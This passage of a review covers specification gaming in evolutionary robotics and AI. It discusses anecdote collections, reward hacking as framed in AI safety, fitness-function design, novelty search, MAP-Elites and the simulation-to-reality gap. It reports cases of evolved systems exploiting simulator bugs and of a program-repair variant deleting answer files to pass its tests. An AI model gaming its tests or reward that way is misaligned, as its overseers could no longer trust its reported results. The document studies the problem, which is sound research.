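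Sims's case shows that published reports may include little of what happened. In one of his 1994 papers, he warns that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit errors in the simulated physics, and that it can be necessary to stop them from gaining speed by falling over. He doesn't say how many runs these problems spoiled.

Chance played a large part in some of the other discoveries. Reviewers of a paper on Avida noticed that the data fell into two groups, and the researchers then found that some programs had doubled their length by copying themselves twice. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found costly genes that survived because they overlapped with essential ones. He thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting recognised it as something that happens in nature. Carole Knibbe considered a link between mutation rate and genome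 size trivial until a biologist she met in a corridor told her otherwise. Nobody knows how many similar results went unrecognised because the right reviewer or colleague never saw them.

The published literature therefore understates how often experiments go wrong, and anyone who adopts a method from a paper should expect more trouble than the paper reports. The collection has the opposite bias, because it contains only surprises.

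### Why 32 cases give no rate

Suppose researchers have carried out N runs, that a share p of them gave a striking unintended result, and that a share q of those results reached the collection. The expected number of reports is

N × p × q.

The following numbers are invented.

| Runs (N) | Share with a striking result (p) | Striking results | Share that reached the collection (q) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
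| 100,000 | 32% | 32,000 | 0.1% | 32 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 32% | 32 |

The rate in the first row is 320 times the rate in the last, yet both give 32 reports. Nobody knows N or q. The organisers chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, but that was only the last step in the selection. Many people who saw something odd may never have submitted it.

The share of runs affected can also differ greatly from the share of projects affected. If 100 projects of 50 runs each had one run that produced an unintended solution, every project would have something to report, but only 2 per cent of runs would be affected. If instead ten of the projects had a loophole that every run exploited, 10 per cent of runs would be affected, but the other 90 projects would have nothing to report.

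Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their examples that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". The examples can't establish this, though as experienced researchers they may well be right. The first of these two scenarios shows how surprise could be familiar to everyone in a field and still occur in few runs. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help estimate the rate per researcher. Estimating the rate per run would require a record of every run, including the unsurprising ones.

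A few entries come from experiments with such a record. The step counter evolved in one population out of 50. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded Avida programs for the hard task of checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Programs that could do it evolved in about half of the populations. In several of these, some of the mutations leading to success were harmful, and two of them halved the program's fitness. These rates apply only to these two tasks, and both results were successes.

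Selection for good stories doesn't necessarily make the problem look worse than it is. A creature that falls over instead of walking is funny and easy to spot on video, while an exploit that looks like ordinary good performance may never be noticed or reported. Readers may also wrongly conclude that the experimenters were careless. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome.

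### What the collection establishes

One genuine case is enough to show that something can happen. The collection shows that competent researchers can choose a sensible scoring method, get excellent scores and still not have what they wanted. It also shows that this can happen with things as different as simulated bodies, program repairs, lenses, neural networks and game players.

The strongest evidence in a collection of reports is the same problem recurring in separate projects. Sims and Krcah used different simulators more than a decade apart, and both bred tall bodies that scored well by toppling. The writer Gwern Branwen reports in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that Taylor and Massey had to build many checks into their 2001 reconstruction of Sims's work because the creatures kept breaking the physics engine. When separate teams with separate code meet the same problem, the cause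 is probably the combination of a simple score, a free choice of body and approximate physics, rather than one programmer's mistake.

The teams are less independent than a list of more than 50 researchers suggests. Jeff Clune, one of the three organisers, worked on at least four of the experiments. However, Sims, Ray, Feldt and the developers of GenProg worked separately on quite different problems.

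The problem also occurs outside evolutionary methods. Branwen's examples include a reinforcement learning agent from 1998 that was rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles.

### How the stories reached AI safety

AI safety researchers cited the evolved circuits before the collection existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking. They wrote that genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary search, can "often" produce unexpected but formally correct solutions, and cited Thompson's work and the evolved radio. The radio is weak support for "often" because it came from one experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which half of the runs succeeded.

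Amodei and colleagues relied more on variety than on frequency. They argued that reward hacking had appeared in so many domains that it might be a deep and general problem. They also considered an objection: perhaps the cases have little in common, and each merely shows that one designer chose a bad objective. They replied that wrong objectives have general causes, which research could address, and listed six. Several of these fit the evolved cases well:

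- **Partially observed goals.** A designer can reward only what the system or its instruments can measure. Layzell's scoring equipment could not tell a steady oscillator from a radio receiver.
- **Complicated systems.** More code and more available strategies mean more bugs to exploit, as in the simulators of Sims and Cheney.
- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that normally goes with success stops doing so under strong optimisation. Ground speed normally indicates walking, until selection favours tall columns.
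- **Environmental embedding.** Something in the world has to compute the reward, so a system may be able to interfere with it. A GenProg variant deleted the files of correct answers.

This is a good answer to the claim that the cases have nothing in common, but it doesn't show how often a careful designer would run into one of these problems. Amodei and colleagues accepted that developers could often correct such problems without much harm in the simple systems of the time. They expected the problems to become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex, but old anecdotes can't be used to test that prediction.

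In April 2018, a month after the preprint, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna posted *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that combined several existing collections, including those of Branwen and of Lehman and colleagues. It began with 30 examples, and readers later contributed 20 more through an online form. Krakovna included only clear hacks, not results that were just surprising or poor, which ruled out much of the collection by Lehman and colleagues. In *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compared such hacks to a student copying another student's homework. Forum posts were still linking to the list in July 2026.

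The list's length depends partly on publicity, so its growth doesn't show how common the problem is. A comment on another posting of *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions a number of new submissions after a burst of attention. The lists also borrow from one another, so the *Q\*bert* player, which appears in all three, counts as only one case.

### Objections to arguing from lists

Branwen's essay shows how unreliable a popular story can be. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Branwen collected versions spanning decades and could not trace any of them to an original report. They differed in almost every detail, including the country, the number of photographs and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or badly developed film. The probable source is a talk in the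 early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network had learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that people repeated the suggestion until it was accepted as fact, and that the original researchers had prepared their images in a way that ruled it out.

Branwen objects to telling the story even as a parable, because a myth does not show how common or serious the fault is. It may also suggest that AI systems fail in obvious and amusing ways, when the failures that matter most may be hard to see. The second point applies equally to true stories, including those in the 2018 collection, whose creatures and robots are amusing.

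The collection is much better sourced than the tank story, since it names the experimenters and most of them helped to write it. Some later lists have weaker sources. Branwen suggests replacing the tank story with real examples, but three of these come from the researcher Alex Irpan, who said they were second-hand and he had seen no videos of them. Another is credited only to a username. Even well-documented cases change when they are retold. Branwen writes that the evolved radio circuits did their assigned job, although they only amplified outside signals. A forum post, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, which cites an account by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mistakenly calls the oscillator an oscilloscope.

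*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) questions the framework by comparing three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases and looking for aspects that a purely technical classification misses. Nearly all the evolved cases happened in a laboratory and usually wasted a researcher's time, so they show almost nothing about how organisations adopt a faulty system or who suffers when it fails.

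Krakovna argues that the list can change people's minds about fixing loopholes. People who hear of a single case tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. After 50 cases, Krakovna argues, it is easier to see that this approach does not scale, because 50 loopholes do not seem obvious in hindsight the way a single one does.

The repair histories give this some support. Krcah closed one loophole and immediately encountered another, and Ofria succeeded only on the third attempt. But Ellefsen's team needed only to shuffle the order of the food, and one change to the start of each trial stopped Sims's creatures from benefiting from a fall. Lehman and colleagues also observe that researchers' intuitions improve with experience, although even veterans get comical results when they first try a new simulator. Skill therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The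 anecdotes can't show how much it helps, because they leave out the loopholes that experienced designers closed before the first run.

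## Surveys and experiments on fitness design

Surveys of published experiments cover fitness functions that worked as well as ones that failed, and a few experiments test several fitness functions on the same task. Both are better evidence than anecdotes for judging how much the choice of fitness function matters.

### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, reviewed experiments that involved real robots and sorted them by how much each fitness function assumed about the solution. Their main distinction is between behavioural and aggregate fitness. Behavioural fitness rewards actions the designer thinks the task needs, such as turning when a front sensor detects a wall. Aggregate fitness measures only whether the robot completed the task, or how much of it, regardless of method.

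The table shows how all seven classes apply to one task, driving to a lamp. The last column gives the number of experiments that Nelson and colleagues list in each class.

| Class | Prior knowledge of the solution | A possible score for reaching the lamp | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | How closely the motor commands match those of a human driver | 0 |
| Behavioural | High | Turning towards the brighter side and driving forward | 10 |
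| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Straight driving at first, then approaching the lamp | 5 |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, plus time spent facing it | 24 |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, first in an empty arena and later among walls | 2 |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the lamp before a rival robot | 2 |
| Aggregate | Very low | Reaching the lamp | 10 |

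A tailored score combines a measure of success with hints about how to achieve it, and the hints can be wrong. In an arena with many walls, for example, a robot may have to turn away from a lamp to reach it, so rewarding the robot for facing the lamp would favour a worse route.

### What the survey found

Behavioural and tailored scores account for 34 of the 53 experiments, so most researchers built at least part of a solution into the score. The balance shifted over time from behavioural scores, used in ten experiments from 1996 to 2001, to aggregate scores, used in ten from 2000 to 2004. However, in most of the aggregate experiments the robot only had to walk or move around, and some of the robots had no sensors.

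The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four simpler ones, such as finding a peg, picking it up, carrying it to the edge of an arena and dropping it. Even these did not always require a detailed score. In 1997 Stefano Nolfi evolved robots for the peg task with an extremely complex scoring procedure that allowed only one overall strategy, and they succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Three years later, Nakamura evolved almost the same behaviour by scoring only how quickly the robot finished, although this work was entirely in simulation and used a series of easier starting positions.

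Experiments on walking have also used both complicated and simple fitness scores. Gomi and Ide multiplied together measures of leg movement, motor current, balance and how often the robot's belly scraped the floor. Earon and colleagues measured only how far their robot walked on a treadmill, and got working gaits after 23 generations. Their result shows that a complicated score was not essential, but it doesn't show that the simpler score was better, because the robots and controllers differed.

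Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2000, using four scores to evolve controllers that pushed a box. The simplest was the distance the box moved, minus half the final distance between box and robot. Others rewarded particular sensor readings or wheel speeds. All four runs settled on a solution within 250 generations, and the researchers reported that the simplest score produced the best solution. Nelson and colleagues caution that the result is not statistically strong enough to apply to other tasks.

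In *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis compared aggregate, behavioural and tailored fitness functions on one real robot, which had to drive around obstacles to a target. Each function guided 80 generations of evolution. They then rated efficiency out of 4, based on closeness to the target, time, distance from obstacles and speed. The average ratings over four courses were 3.786 for the aggregate function, 3.737 for the behavioural and 3.790 for the tailored.

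These near-equal results are weak evidence about the scores, because the genetic algorithm only adjusted the boundaries between categories such as "close" and "away" in a hand-written set of steering rules. Those rules already took the direction of the target as an input. The behavioural score had no term for the target, yet the robot still came within 7 cm of it on the first course, presumably because the rules steered it there.

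Nelson and colleagues can't compare how often each class succeeds, because they expect that most failed attempts were never published. They also simplified some of the formulas in their survey. They summarise Ziegler and Banzhaf's 2001 experiment on driving and obstacle avoidance as minimising only the difference between the two wheel speeds. A robot standing still would get a perfect score on that formula, but the reported controllers drove around successfully. Either the summary omits part of the method or something else in the experiment kept the robots moving.

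### The corridor formula, term by term

The formula that Floreano and Mondada used for their Khepera in 1994 is a behavioural score:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

It contains no measure of laps completed or distance travelled. To see what it rewards, let l and r be the speeds of the left and right wheels as fractions of the maximum, with negative values for backward rotation. Then take

V = (|l| + |r|) / 2 and Δv = |l − r| / 2.

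Floreano and Mondada state only that both quantities lie between 0 and 1. This scaling meets that condition and matches their plot of the formula for i = 0.4, which reaches 0.6 when both wheels turn at full speed in the same direction. The table assumes a moderate sensor reading of i = 0.2.

| Movement | l, r | V | Δv | Φ | V × (1 − i) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at full speed | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
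| Gentle curve | 1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Pivot around one wheel | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Spin on the spot | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last column shows the formula the researchers tried first. Mondada and Floreano recall in *Evolution of neural control structures* that V × (1 − i) had seemed the best indicator of the behaviour they wanted. But the robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space in the arena, which kept their wheels turning fast and the walls at a distance. The researchers therefore added a factor to penalise turning, and tried several versions before settling on the square root.

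The square root increases the penalty for slight turns. For the gentle curve, the straightness factor is 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, so the robot loses 32 per cent of its score. Without the root it would lose 10 per cent. Lund and Miglino later squared the difference instead, which would reduce the score by only 1 per cent on the same scale, and their Khepera also learned to drive around and avoid obstacles reliably. Nobody compared the versions directly, so the root may have mattered only in the Lausanne arena.

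On the real robot, whether the slow early controllers hit a wall depended largely on where they started. By about the 50th generation, evolution had reached a stable balance between the three factors, and after that only the speed increased. It levelled off at 60 per cent of the maximum, even when the run continued to 200 generations. In later papers, the researchers gave the figure as about 70 per cent and about three quarters.

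The evolved robot also did better than a hand-designed controller based on one of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. In that design, each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite one. In a symmetrical corner, sensors on both sides respond equally, their effects cancel out, and the robot stops. The evolved network did not get stuck there because its outputs also depended on the wheels' recent motion.

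The fitness formula V × (1 − i) produced circling in the first arena, but it was also enough for the later charger experiment, because the limited battery made a different behaviour worthwhile. In a third experiment, Mondada and Floreano gave the robot a gripper and scored only the number of balls it picked up. The robot learned to drive backwards until it sensed something, then turn to face it and grip.

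The ball count was an aggregate score, but the experimenters had supplied knowledge in other ways. A fixed routine lowered the gripper, closed it, lifted the ball and released it, so the network only had to trigger the routine. The gripper also needed protection from controllers that tried to grip the walls. Even when the score is simple, a good deal of human design can go into the robot's body, surroundings or built-in actions.

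### Fitness space

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai propose comparing scores along three scales, which together form what they call fitness space.

- Functional to behavioural. A functional score measures how the controller works, such as the rhythm of the signals it sends to a robot's legs. A behavioural score, in their usage, measures effects such as the distance covered, so it is closer to what Nelson and colleagues call aggregate.
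- External to internal. An external score needs information that the robot can't obtain for itself, such as its exact distance from a wall. A simulator supplies this for free, but a real robot would need an overhead camera or a similar device.
- Explicit to implicit. A score becomes more explicit as the designer adds more conditions.

They illustrate the scales with two imaginary scores for a walking robot. Let a be how well the leg signals match a chosen rhythm, b the distance covered, c the activity of the motors, and d a reading that is high when the robot's belly is off the floor. The scores are

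f₁ = 2a + b × d
f₂ = c + d

The first is more functional, external and explicit. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1. A robot that moves its legs in the chosen rhythm but stays in place has a = 1 and b = 0, and scores 2. One that crosses the floor with a different rhythm has a = 0, b = 1 and d = 1, and scores 1. Selection would favour the designer's rhythm over a better way of walking.

The second score assumes much less and needs no outside equipment. However, Floreano and Urzelai point out that it could produce robots that "dance" in place, since a robot can keep its motors running and its belly off the floor without moving forward.

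The two scores fail in opposite ways. Fitness space can be used to describe how they differ, but not to choose between them. Floreano and Urzelai acknowledge this limit and say that there is no way to derive a fitness function from a description of the desired result.

### The bootstrap problem and deception

An aggregate score avoids the fault in f₁, because it rewards any method that does the task. Nelson and colleagues consider such scores necessary for evolving complex behaviour that people have not already worked out. But a hard task can lead to the bootstrap problem, in which every candidate in the first generation scores zero and selection cannot favour any of them.

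If a random controller completes the task with probability p, the chance that at least one of N controllers does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each random controller succeeds with probability p. If p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 controllers succeeds is about 63 per cent, so evolution can probably begin at once. If p = 0.0001, the chance is only about 1 per cent. If later generations do no better than random ones, the first success then takes 10,000 trials on average. At 29 seconds per controller, as in the corridor experiment, that is more than three days of driving before selection begins. A task that needs several steps in the right order can easily have a much lower p.

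The bootstrap problem leaves a population without guidance, and the obvious remedy is to reward partial progress. This can cause deception, in which local improvements in the score lead away from the best solution. Suppose a robot scores higher the shorter its straight-line distance to a goal. A robot in a dead end 20 cm from the goal scores better than one that has turned back and is 60 cm away on the correct route, so selection favours the robot in the dead end.

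### Easier tasks, opponents and additional objectives

One solution to the bootstrap problem is to begin with an easier task. The Sussex group evolved its triangle-seeking robot in three stages of 20 generations. The first rewarded moving away from the wall opposite the target, the second approaching a single target, and the third approaching the triangle while avoiding the other shape. A stage can start only if the population from the previous stage has some of the ability the new one requires, so the designer must divide the task into suitable steps. Nelson and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee such a sequence exists for a hard task, and that the controllers may end up following the designer's plan.

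Nakamura changed the starting position instead of the score. The simulated robot began with the peg already in its gripper, so it only had to drive to the edge and let go. After 100 generations, the peg started directly in front of the gripper, and after another 400 the robot started at a random position. The score was always the time remaining when the robot finished. Changing the starting position leaves the search more freedom than changing the score, but the choice of positions still guides it towards a particular sequence of actions.

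Competition can make a task harder without the designer planning the stages. In 1998 Nolfi and Floreano evolved one population of robots to chase and another to escape. If the chaser caught its prey at time t in a trial with a maximum length of T, the scores were

prey: t / T
chaser: 1 − t / T.

As each population improved, the other faced better opponents. Both became competent after about 25 generations, but their performance then rose and fell in cycles. A population can get better at countering its current opponents while losing its ability to deal with earlier ones. Testing robots against both current opponents and past champions reduced the cycling somewhat.

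Competition does not solve the bootstrap problem if no controller can win at first. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that raced to find each other's marker in a maze. A controller gained 1.5 points for a win and lost 0.5 points for a draw and 1 point for a defeat. In any generation without a win, the computer scored controllers on distance travelled instead. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-written controllers for the same game.

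Another approach, multi-objective selection, keeps objectives separate instead of combining them into one score. Suppose controller A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for avoiding walls, B scores 0.6 for each, and C scores 0.5 for each. If the scores are added with equal weights, B beats A by 1.2 to 1.1. If speed counts double, A wins by 2.0 to 1.8. Multi-objective selection keeps both A and B, because each is better than the other on one objective, but can discard C, which is worse than B on both. The designer can then choose between A and B after seeing how they behave.

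Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested this approach on maze navigation, flocking and a task that robots could do only by cooperating. They report that it produced more varied behaviours, and that an additional objective could solve the bootstrap problem by guiding the early generations. Nelson and colleagues note that choosing the objectives can take considerable knowledge of the solution.

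A review of selection methods, *Beyond black-box optimization*, distinguishes changes to the definition of a good solution from changes that only help the search find one. It also separates methods that need knowledge of the task from those that don't. Staged tasks and additional objectives usually need such knowledge, while novelty search is meant to work without it.

### Novelty search

Kenneth Stanley's argument for novelty search draws on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they liked from a set of variations. One result was a picture of a skull. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley describes an attempt to evolve the skull again by selecting images for their resemblance to it. After 30,000 generations the results were terrible. The images that led to the skull on Picbreeder did not look like a skull, and people had kept them because they were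 interesting for other reasons. Stanley argues that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made things worse, since it would have rejected those intermediate images more reliably.

Joel Lehman and Stanley had already turned this idea into an algorithm, which they presented in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It selects candidates for behaving differently from those before them:

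1. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour numerically, such as a robot's final position in a maze.
2. The computer tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with the rest of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours, and finds the k most similar ones.
4. It calculates the candidate's novelty as its average distance from those k neighbours: ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.
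5. It adds sufficiently novel behaviours to the archive, breeds from the most novel candidates, and returns to step 2.

With k = 3, a robot that finishes 2, 3 and 4 cm from its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 3 cm. One that finishes 30, 40 and 50 cm away has a novelty of 40 cm and is much more likely to reproduce. Once many robots have ended up in the same blind alley, a robot that finishes there has almost no novelty, even if the alley is close to the goal. The run ends when a robot reaches the goal. The experimenter still has to define the goal, but closeness to it plays no part in selection.

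In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared novelty search with selection for closeness to the goal in simulated mazes. In the harder maze, which had blind alleys near the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and selection for closeness in 3 of 40. Novelty search also did significantly better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. They concluded that some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective.

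A maze with a misleading distance measure favours novelty search. The enclosure also helps, because robots that keep finishing in new places will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new positions outside, and novelty search seldom solved the maze.

A detailed description of behaviour causes the same difficulty. If each measurement has ten distinguishable levels, a description with n measurements allows 10^n different behaviours. A final position needs two numbers, which allow 100 possibilities, while positions at five moments need ten numbers, which allow ten billion. Testing each of those once would take about 116 days, even at a thousandth of a second per test. Many of the combinations would be impossible in practice, but the search could still spend a very long time on differences that don't matter.

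A shorter description of a robot's behavior makes the search manageable but reintroduces the designer's knowledge. A designer who describes a robot only by its final position has already decided that its route and speed are unimportant. This is reasonable in a maze, but for an unfamiliar task, choosing a good description may be as hard as choosing a good score.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful progress towards it is as a guide. The skull and the harder maze are consistent with this. For simple tasks like the corridor experiment, where searching for novelty would turn up many different ways of hitting a wall, an ordinary score often works well.

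### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which produced the six-legged robot's elbow gait, looks for both variety and quality. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune developed it after novelty search. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a score and a few traits, and divides each trait into ranges. Every combination of ranges forms one cell of a grid.
2. The computer creates some random candidates, tests them, and places each in the cell that matches its traits.
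3. It picks a candidate from the grid at random, copies it with small changes, and tests the copy.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell is occupied, the one with the higher score stays.
5. The computer repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches a set limit.

A candidate competes only with others in the same cell. In an ordinary run, a slow, unusual gait would lose to a faster, common one, but here it survives as long as no faster gait shares its traits, and its descendants may be better.

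The grid grows quickly with the number of traits. If the experimenter divides the time each foot spends on the ground into five ranges, the grid for a six-legged robot has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. With twelve such traits, it would have about 244 million. The experimenter therefore has to use few traits or wide ranges.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites help a search escape from a misleading score, but they do not prevent unintended solutions, because neither separates clever solutions from those that exploit a fault in the simulator. Novelty search would reward a creature that a collision bug throws into the air, because it behaves very differently from one that walks. If height were one of the traits, MAP-Elites would give that creature its own cell, where no walking creature could displace it.

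### Designing a score in practice

Floreano and Urzelai describe the usual method of fitness design as trial and error, in which a designer writes a score from experience, tries it, and gradually changes it to add requirements. Nelson and colleagues give the same account of behavioural and tailored scores. A project plan should therefore allow for several rounds of revision to the score, especially if each round takes days on a real robot.

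Some published fitness formulas seem to include repairs of this kind. Capi and Doya rewarded a robot for visiting three places in the right order, but deducted 30 points from any robot that only spun on the spot. Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved robot bodies for the distance they travelled, and let each one settle before measuring so that it could not score by falling over. Sims had taken a similar precaution ten years earlier, and anyone evolving bodies for distance can do so from the start.

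A designer can find some loopholes without running an experiment by calculating the scores of a few useless robots, such as one that stands still, spins at full speed, falls over or pushes against a wall. For the fitness function V × (1 − i), this takes a minute and shows that spinning in open space scores as well as driving straight. Weimer's advice to ask whether an empty program could pass the tests applies the same check to software.

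The designer also has to watch the robots, preferably from the first few generations, because calculation won't reveal a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Rising scores are not enough, since the scores of the circling Kheperas would have risen too. Nelson and colleagues explain that when scores level off, it usually means they no longer separate better controllers from worse ones, which can happen long before the robots do the task well.

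Recording a measure that plays no part in selection helps designers detect unintended solutions. In the corridor, the number of completed laps would have revealed a robot that circled in one place, however high its score. If the designer later adds laps to the formula, selection will act on laps too, and the designer will need a different measure as a check.

Adding a penalty is also not the only way to repair a score. Marocco and Floreano left out the term for walls when they evolved a larger robot with a camera. Their formula, for wheel speeds l and r, was

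(l + r) − |l − r|,

which equals twice the speed of the slower wheel. It therefore rewards speed and straight driving together, and gives a spinning robot a negative score. The robot learned to avoid the walls of its simple arena within 15 generations.

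## Experiments on transfer from simulation to real robots

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs which worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly "completely fail on real robots". He argued that a robot's movements are very hard to simulate, and that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they are supposed to measure. If he was right, the usual practice of evolving a controller in simulation and then loading it onto a robot was unlikely to work.

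The first attempts gave mixed results. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reviews several of them. Miglino and colleagues evolved controllers in a very crude model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Nolfi and colleagues had little success moving controllers from simulation to a Khepera robot, but a few more generations of evolution on the real robot fixed them. Yamauchi and Beer used the manufacturer's simulator of a larger robot, and their controllers worked almost as well on the real one.

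The reality gap is therefore a matter of degree. For a single controller, it is

gap = score in simulation − score on the real robot.

An inaccurate simulator can cause a gap between simulated and real performance in two ways. Its errors may affect every controller slightly, so that each performs a little worse on the robot. Selection may also favour controllers that depend on one of those errors, as with Sims's swimmers, and such controllers can fail almost completely on the robot.

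### An experiment with three levels of noise

The Sussex group had proposed adding random noise to simulators, on the theory that a controller that worked despite noise would also work despite the simulator's inaccuracies. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on the Khepera robot. They measured how the real robot's motors and sensors responded and fitted their simulator's equations to the measurements.

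The robot had two tasks. The first was to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything, in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The second was to drive to a 60-watt lamp at the far end of a larger arena. For each task, the researchers evolved five controllers in simulation at each of three noise levels (none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount), for a total of 30 runs. They then loaded the controllers onto a Khepera and gave each one two marks out of 10, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

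| Task | Noise in the simulator | Mean mark for quality | Mean mark for match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding objects | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding objects | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding objects | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match in both tasks. However, the researchers scored the match by eye, and each average comes from only five runs. A t-test on the individual scores, comparing realistic noise with no noise, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for each task and about 0.01 for the two tasks combined, so only the combined result passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

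A close match did not guarantee good behaviour. The only controller to get 10 for its match, a light-seeker, got 5 for quality.

The avoidance runs also produced an unintended result. Hoping to make the robots turn both ways, Jakobi and colleagues used the speed and straightness terms of Floreano and Mondada's formula but let left and right turns cancel out, so that a robot would lose points only if it turned more one way than the other. Only two of the 15 controllers turned both ways, while eight turned or looped in one direction and the other five followed walls.

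### Controllers that relied on the wrong amount of noise

One controller from the noiseless simulator always turned through exactly ninety degrees, which took the simulated robot repeatedly around the room and scored well. A real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. Even a steady error of 2 degrees a turn would put a robot 16 degrees off course after two laps. The network also did not respond to objects on one side of the robot, which did not matter on the perfect simulated circuit but led the real robot to drive into things.

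Too much noise in the simulator caused a less obvious failure. One controller evolved with double noise sought light almost perfectly in simulation but was useless on the real Khepera robot, scoring 2 out of 10 for how well its behaviour matched the simulation. The robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

The controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit, and their signals fell just below the threshold needed to turn the wheels. In the simulator, noise often pushed both signals over this threshold together, and the robot moved forward.

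Doubling the noise can greatly increase how often both signals cross the threshold together. If each signal lies two standard deviations of the real noise below the threshold, it crosses in about 2.3 per cent of readings, and both cross together in about 0.05 per cent. At ten readings a second, that is less than once every three minutes. With double the noise, the threshold is one standard deviation away, so each signal crosses in 16 per cent of readings and both cross in 2.5 per cent, or about once every four seconds. A trial lasted 20 seconds, so the robot would get about five pushes towards the lamp in the noisier simulator and usually none in reality.

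A difficulty for the theory that noise hides a simulator's mistakes is that noise is itself a feature of the simulator. If noise is always present, selection can favour controllers that depend on it.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi and colleagues thought that their careful, measured approach would soon become impractical for more complicated robots. In the 1997 paper on the T-shaped maze, Jakobi proposed a much cruder kind of simulator. A controller needs accurate physics only for the features it uses, so a designer who can control which features it uses can leave the rest inaccurate. The method has three steps:

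1. Choose the smallest set of interactions between robot and surroundings that could support the behaviour, and model those.
2. Vary everything else in the simulator at random from one trial to the next, by so much that no controller can succeed reliably by depending on it.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly as well, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in them.

The variation has to occur between trials, not only within them. Suppose one controller relies on a quirk of the simulator, scoring 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it is absent, while a second controller doesn't use the quirk and always scores 80. The first controller scores higher if every trial has the quirk, but if only half do, it averages 60 and the second scores higher. The light-seeking controller that depended on double noise had that noise in every trial.

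The maze simulator shows how much a designer can leave out, because it modelled two separate straight corridors instead of a maze. The simulated robot drove down the first corridor, passing a light on one side. The program then turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second corridor, where it had to choose which way to turn. The Khepera's sensors have a range of about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a maze their readings are like those in a straight corridor.

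The simulation was inaccurate at the junction, where a real robot has an opening behind it but the simulated one had a solid wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable, setting them high in some trials, low in some, and random in others. Jakobi also varied the starting angle, the size of the lit section, and the length and width of the corridors between trials, with widths from 13 to 23 cm. To make controllers tolerate errors in the model, Jakobi altered the wheel speeds by up to 1 cm per second and changed how strongly the sensors responded to a wall.

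On a real Khepera, one of the evolved networks turned the right way in all 60 trials. A third of the trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator. A controller that failed 5 per cent of the time would complete 60 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts, so this one probably failed less often than that.

Jakobi then returned to the Sussex gantry robot and its task of approaching a white triangle but not a white square. The group's 1994 controllers had failed completely under flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator did not calculate the lamps' effect. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, it allowed points on black walls any value from 0 to 13, points on white shapes 14 or 15, and points on the floor and ceiling any value at all. How the values changed within these limits varied from trial to trial, so a controller could rely only on the limits.

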